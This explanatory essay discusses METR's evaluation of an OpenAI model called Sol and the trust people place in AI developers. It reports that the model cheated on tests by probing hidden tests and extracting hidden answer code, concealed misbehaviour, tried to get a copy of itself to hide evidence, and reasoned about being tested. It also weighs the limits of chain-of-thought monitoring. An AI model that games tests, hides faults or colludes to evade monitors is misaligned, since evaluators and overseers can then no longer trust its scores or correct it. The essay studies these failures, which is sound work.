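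Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not measure Sol's character alone.

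METR then had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR's tasks are reliable |

An example with invented numbers shows how the same results can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths and cheats mostly on the long ones.

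| Length of task | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating fails | If left out | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops to half for tasks about 10 hours long. If the cheating attempts are left out, it drops to half at about 32 hours, but the rate for the longest tasks is then based on only three attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops to half, so the estimate is beyond the range measured. None of the three methods shows how many of those tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

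The spread matters because people use these estimates to judge how dangerous a model might be. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours would mean Sol could often complete work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. Time horizons have always been imprecise. METR estimated 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range was still narrow enough for METR to conclude that the model was a small step up from earlier ones, but METR did not consider any of the three estimates for Sol robust.

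METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. So the model's cheating left METR more dependent on information from the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

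A score alone is now weak evidence for a specialist, who also needs to see how the model got it. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR says that even this would not be enough to establish whether future models are learning to evade monitoring, and that doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Whether published faults should raise confidence

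METR drew a more favourable conclusion about OpenAI than about its model, Sol. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims. It credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not penalising the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

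METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. This reasoning makes sense if the quality of the monitoring is in doubt, though it may sound impossible to disprove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models have a serious fault and half of all developers monitor well. Good monitoring finds 80% of serious faults and poor monitoring finds 20%, and developers publish whatever they find. When a developer publishes a fault, the chance that it monitors well rises from 50% to 80%, even though its model is now known to be faulty. When a developer finds nothing, the chance that its model is faulty falls from 50% to 17% if its monitoring is good, but only to 44% if its monitoring is poor.

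On this argument, people can reasonably trust a system less and its developer more after the same announcement. They could respond this way to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the argument assumes that developers publish everything they find, and a company that reported selectively would gain the same trust. If publishing faults reliably won confidence, companies would also have a reason to publish faults that make them look good.

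METR's inference from open faults to hidden ones also has a weakness, because detecting obvious faults does not show that well-hidden ones would be detected. METR acknowledges some grounds for this concern. In incidents that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, and METR saw it reason about being tested. OpenAI has since reported that it is less able to monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, which makes the reassurance weaker for that model than for Sol.

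Most people are also unlikely to hear the reassuring part. Transformer's headline was "GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the record rate of cheating and the model's attempts to hide it. Both headlines are fair, but someone who reads only the headline learns that the model cheats, not why a specialist might think better of the company for finding out.

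### Letters and resignations

People who work at AI companies know things that outside experts do not, so their doubts deserve attention. In July 2026, employees in the industry published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, a researcher who feared that AI could wipe out humanity resigned from Anthropic. Either event could mean that insiders have stopped trusting their employers, but people can also want slower development because they distrust rival companies or fear the technology itself.

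An engineer who thinks her own company is careful and its competitors are reckless has a good reason to want the whole industry to slow down, not just her company. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. An engineer who distrusts her own managers would want other measures, such as protection for employees who report dangers, or inspectors the company cannot dismiss. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control the most advanced systems would want to slow down no matter how honest the companies were.

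Executives as well as employees have expressed concern about the pace of AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* has almost the same title as the letter, and the head of OpenAI agreed with him. Employees and executives might still disagree about who should enforce a slower pace. Employees' views on enforcement would be a better measure of their trust in managers than their support for slowing down.

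The resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature, because leaving a job is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter. But the reason the researcher gave concerned the technology, not any lie by Anthropic. He may have doubted the company's ability to make AI safe, or doubted that it had the integrity to stop if it couldn't. Another scientist at Anthropic also takes the danger seriously, so fear of the technology is not enough by itself to make people leave.

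Neither event shows how many insiders have lost confidence. People who sign letters or resign in public are unusual, and colleagues who disagree rarely publish letters of their own. Many insiders may also have had doubts for years, as 39% of Pew's private-sector experts did in 2024. An anonymous annual survey of employees could measure the change. It could also separate the three kinds of distrust by asking employees whether they would still want to slow down if their company had no competitors, and whether they would if someone else ran it.
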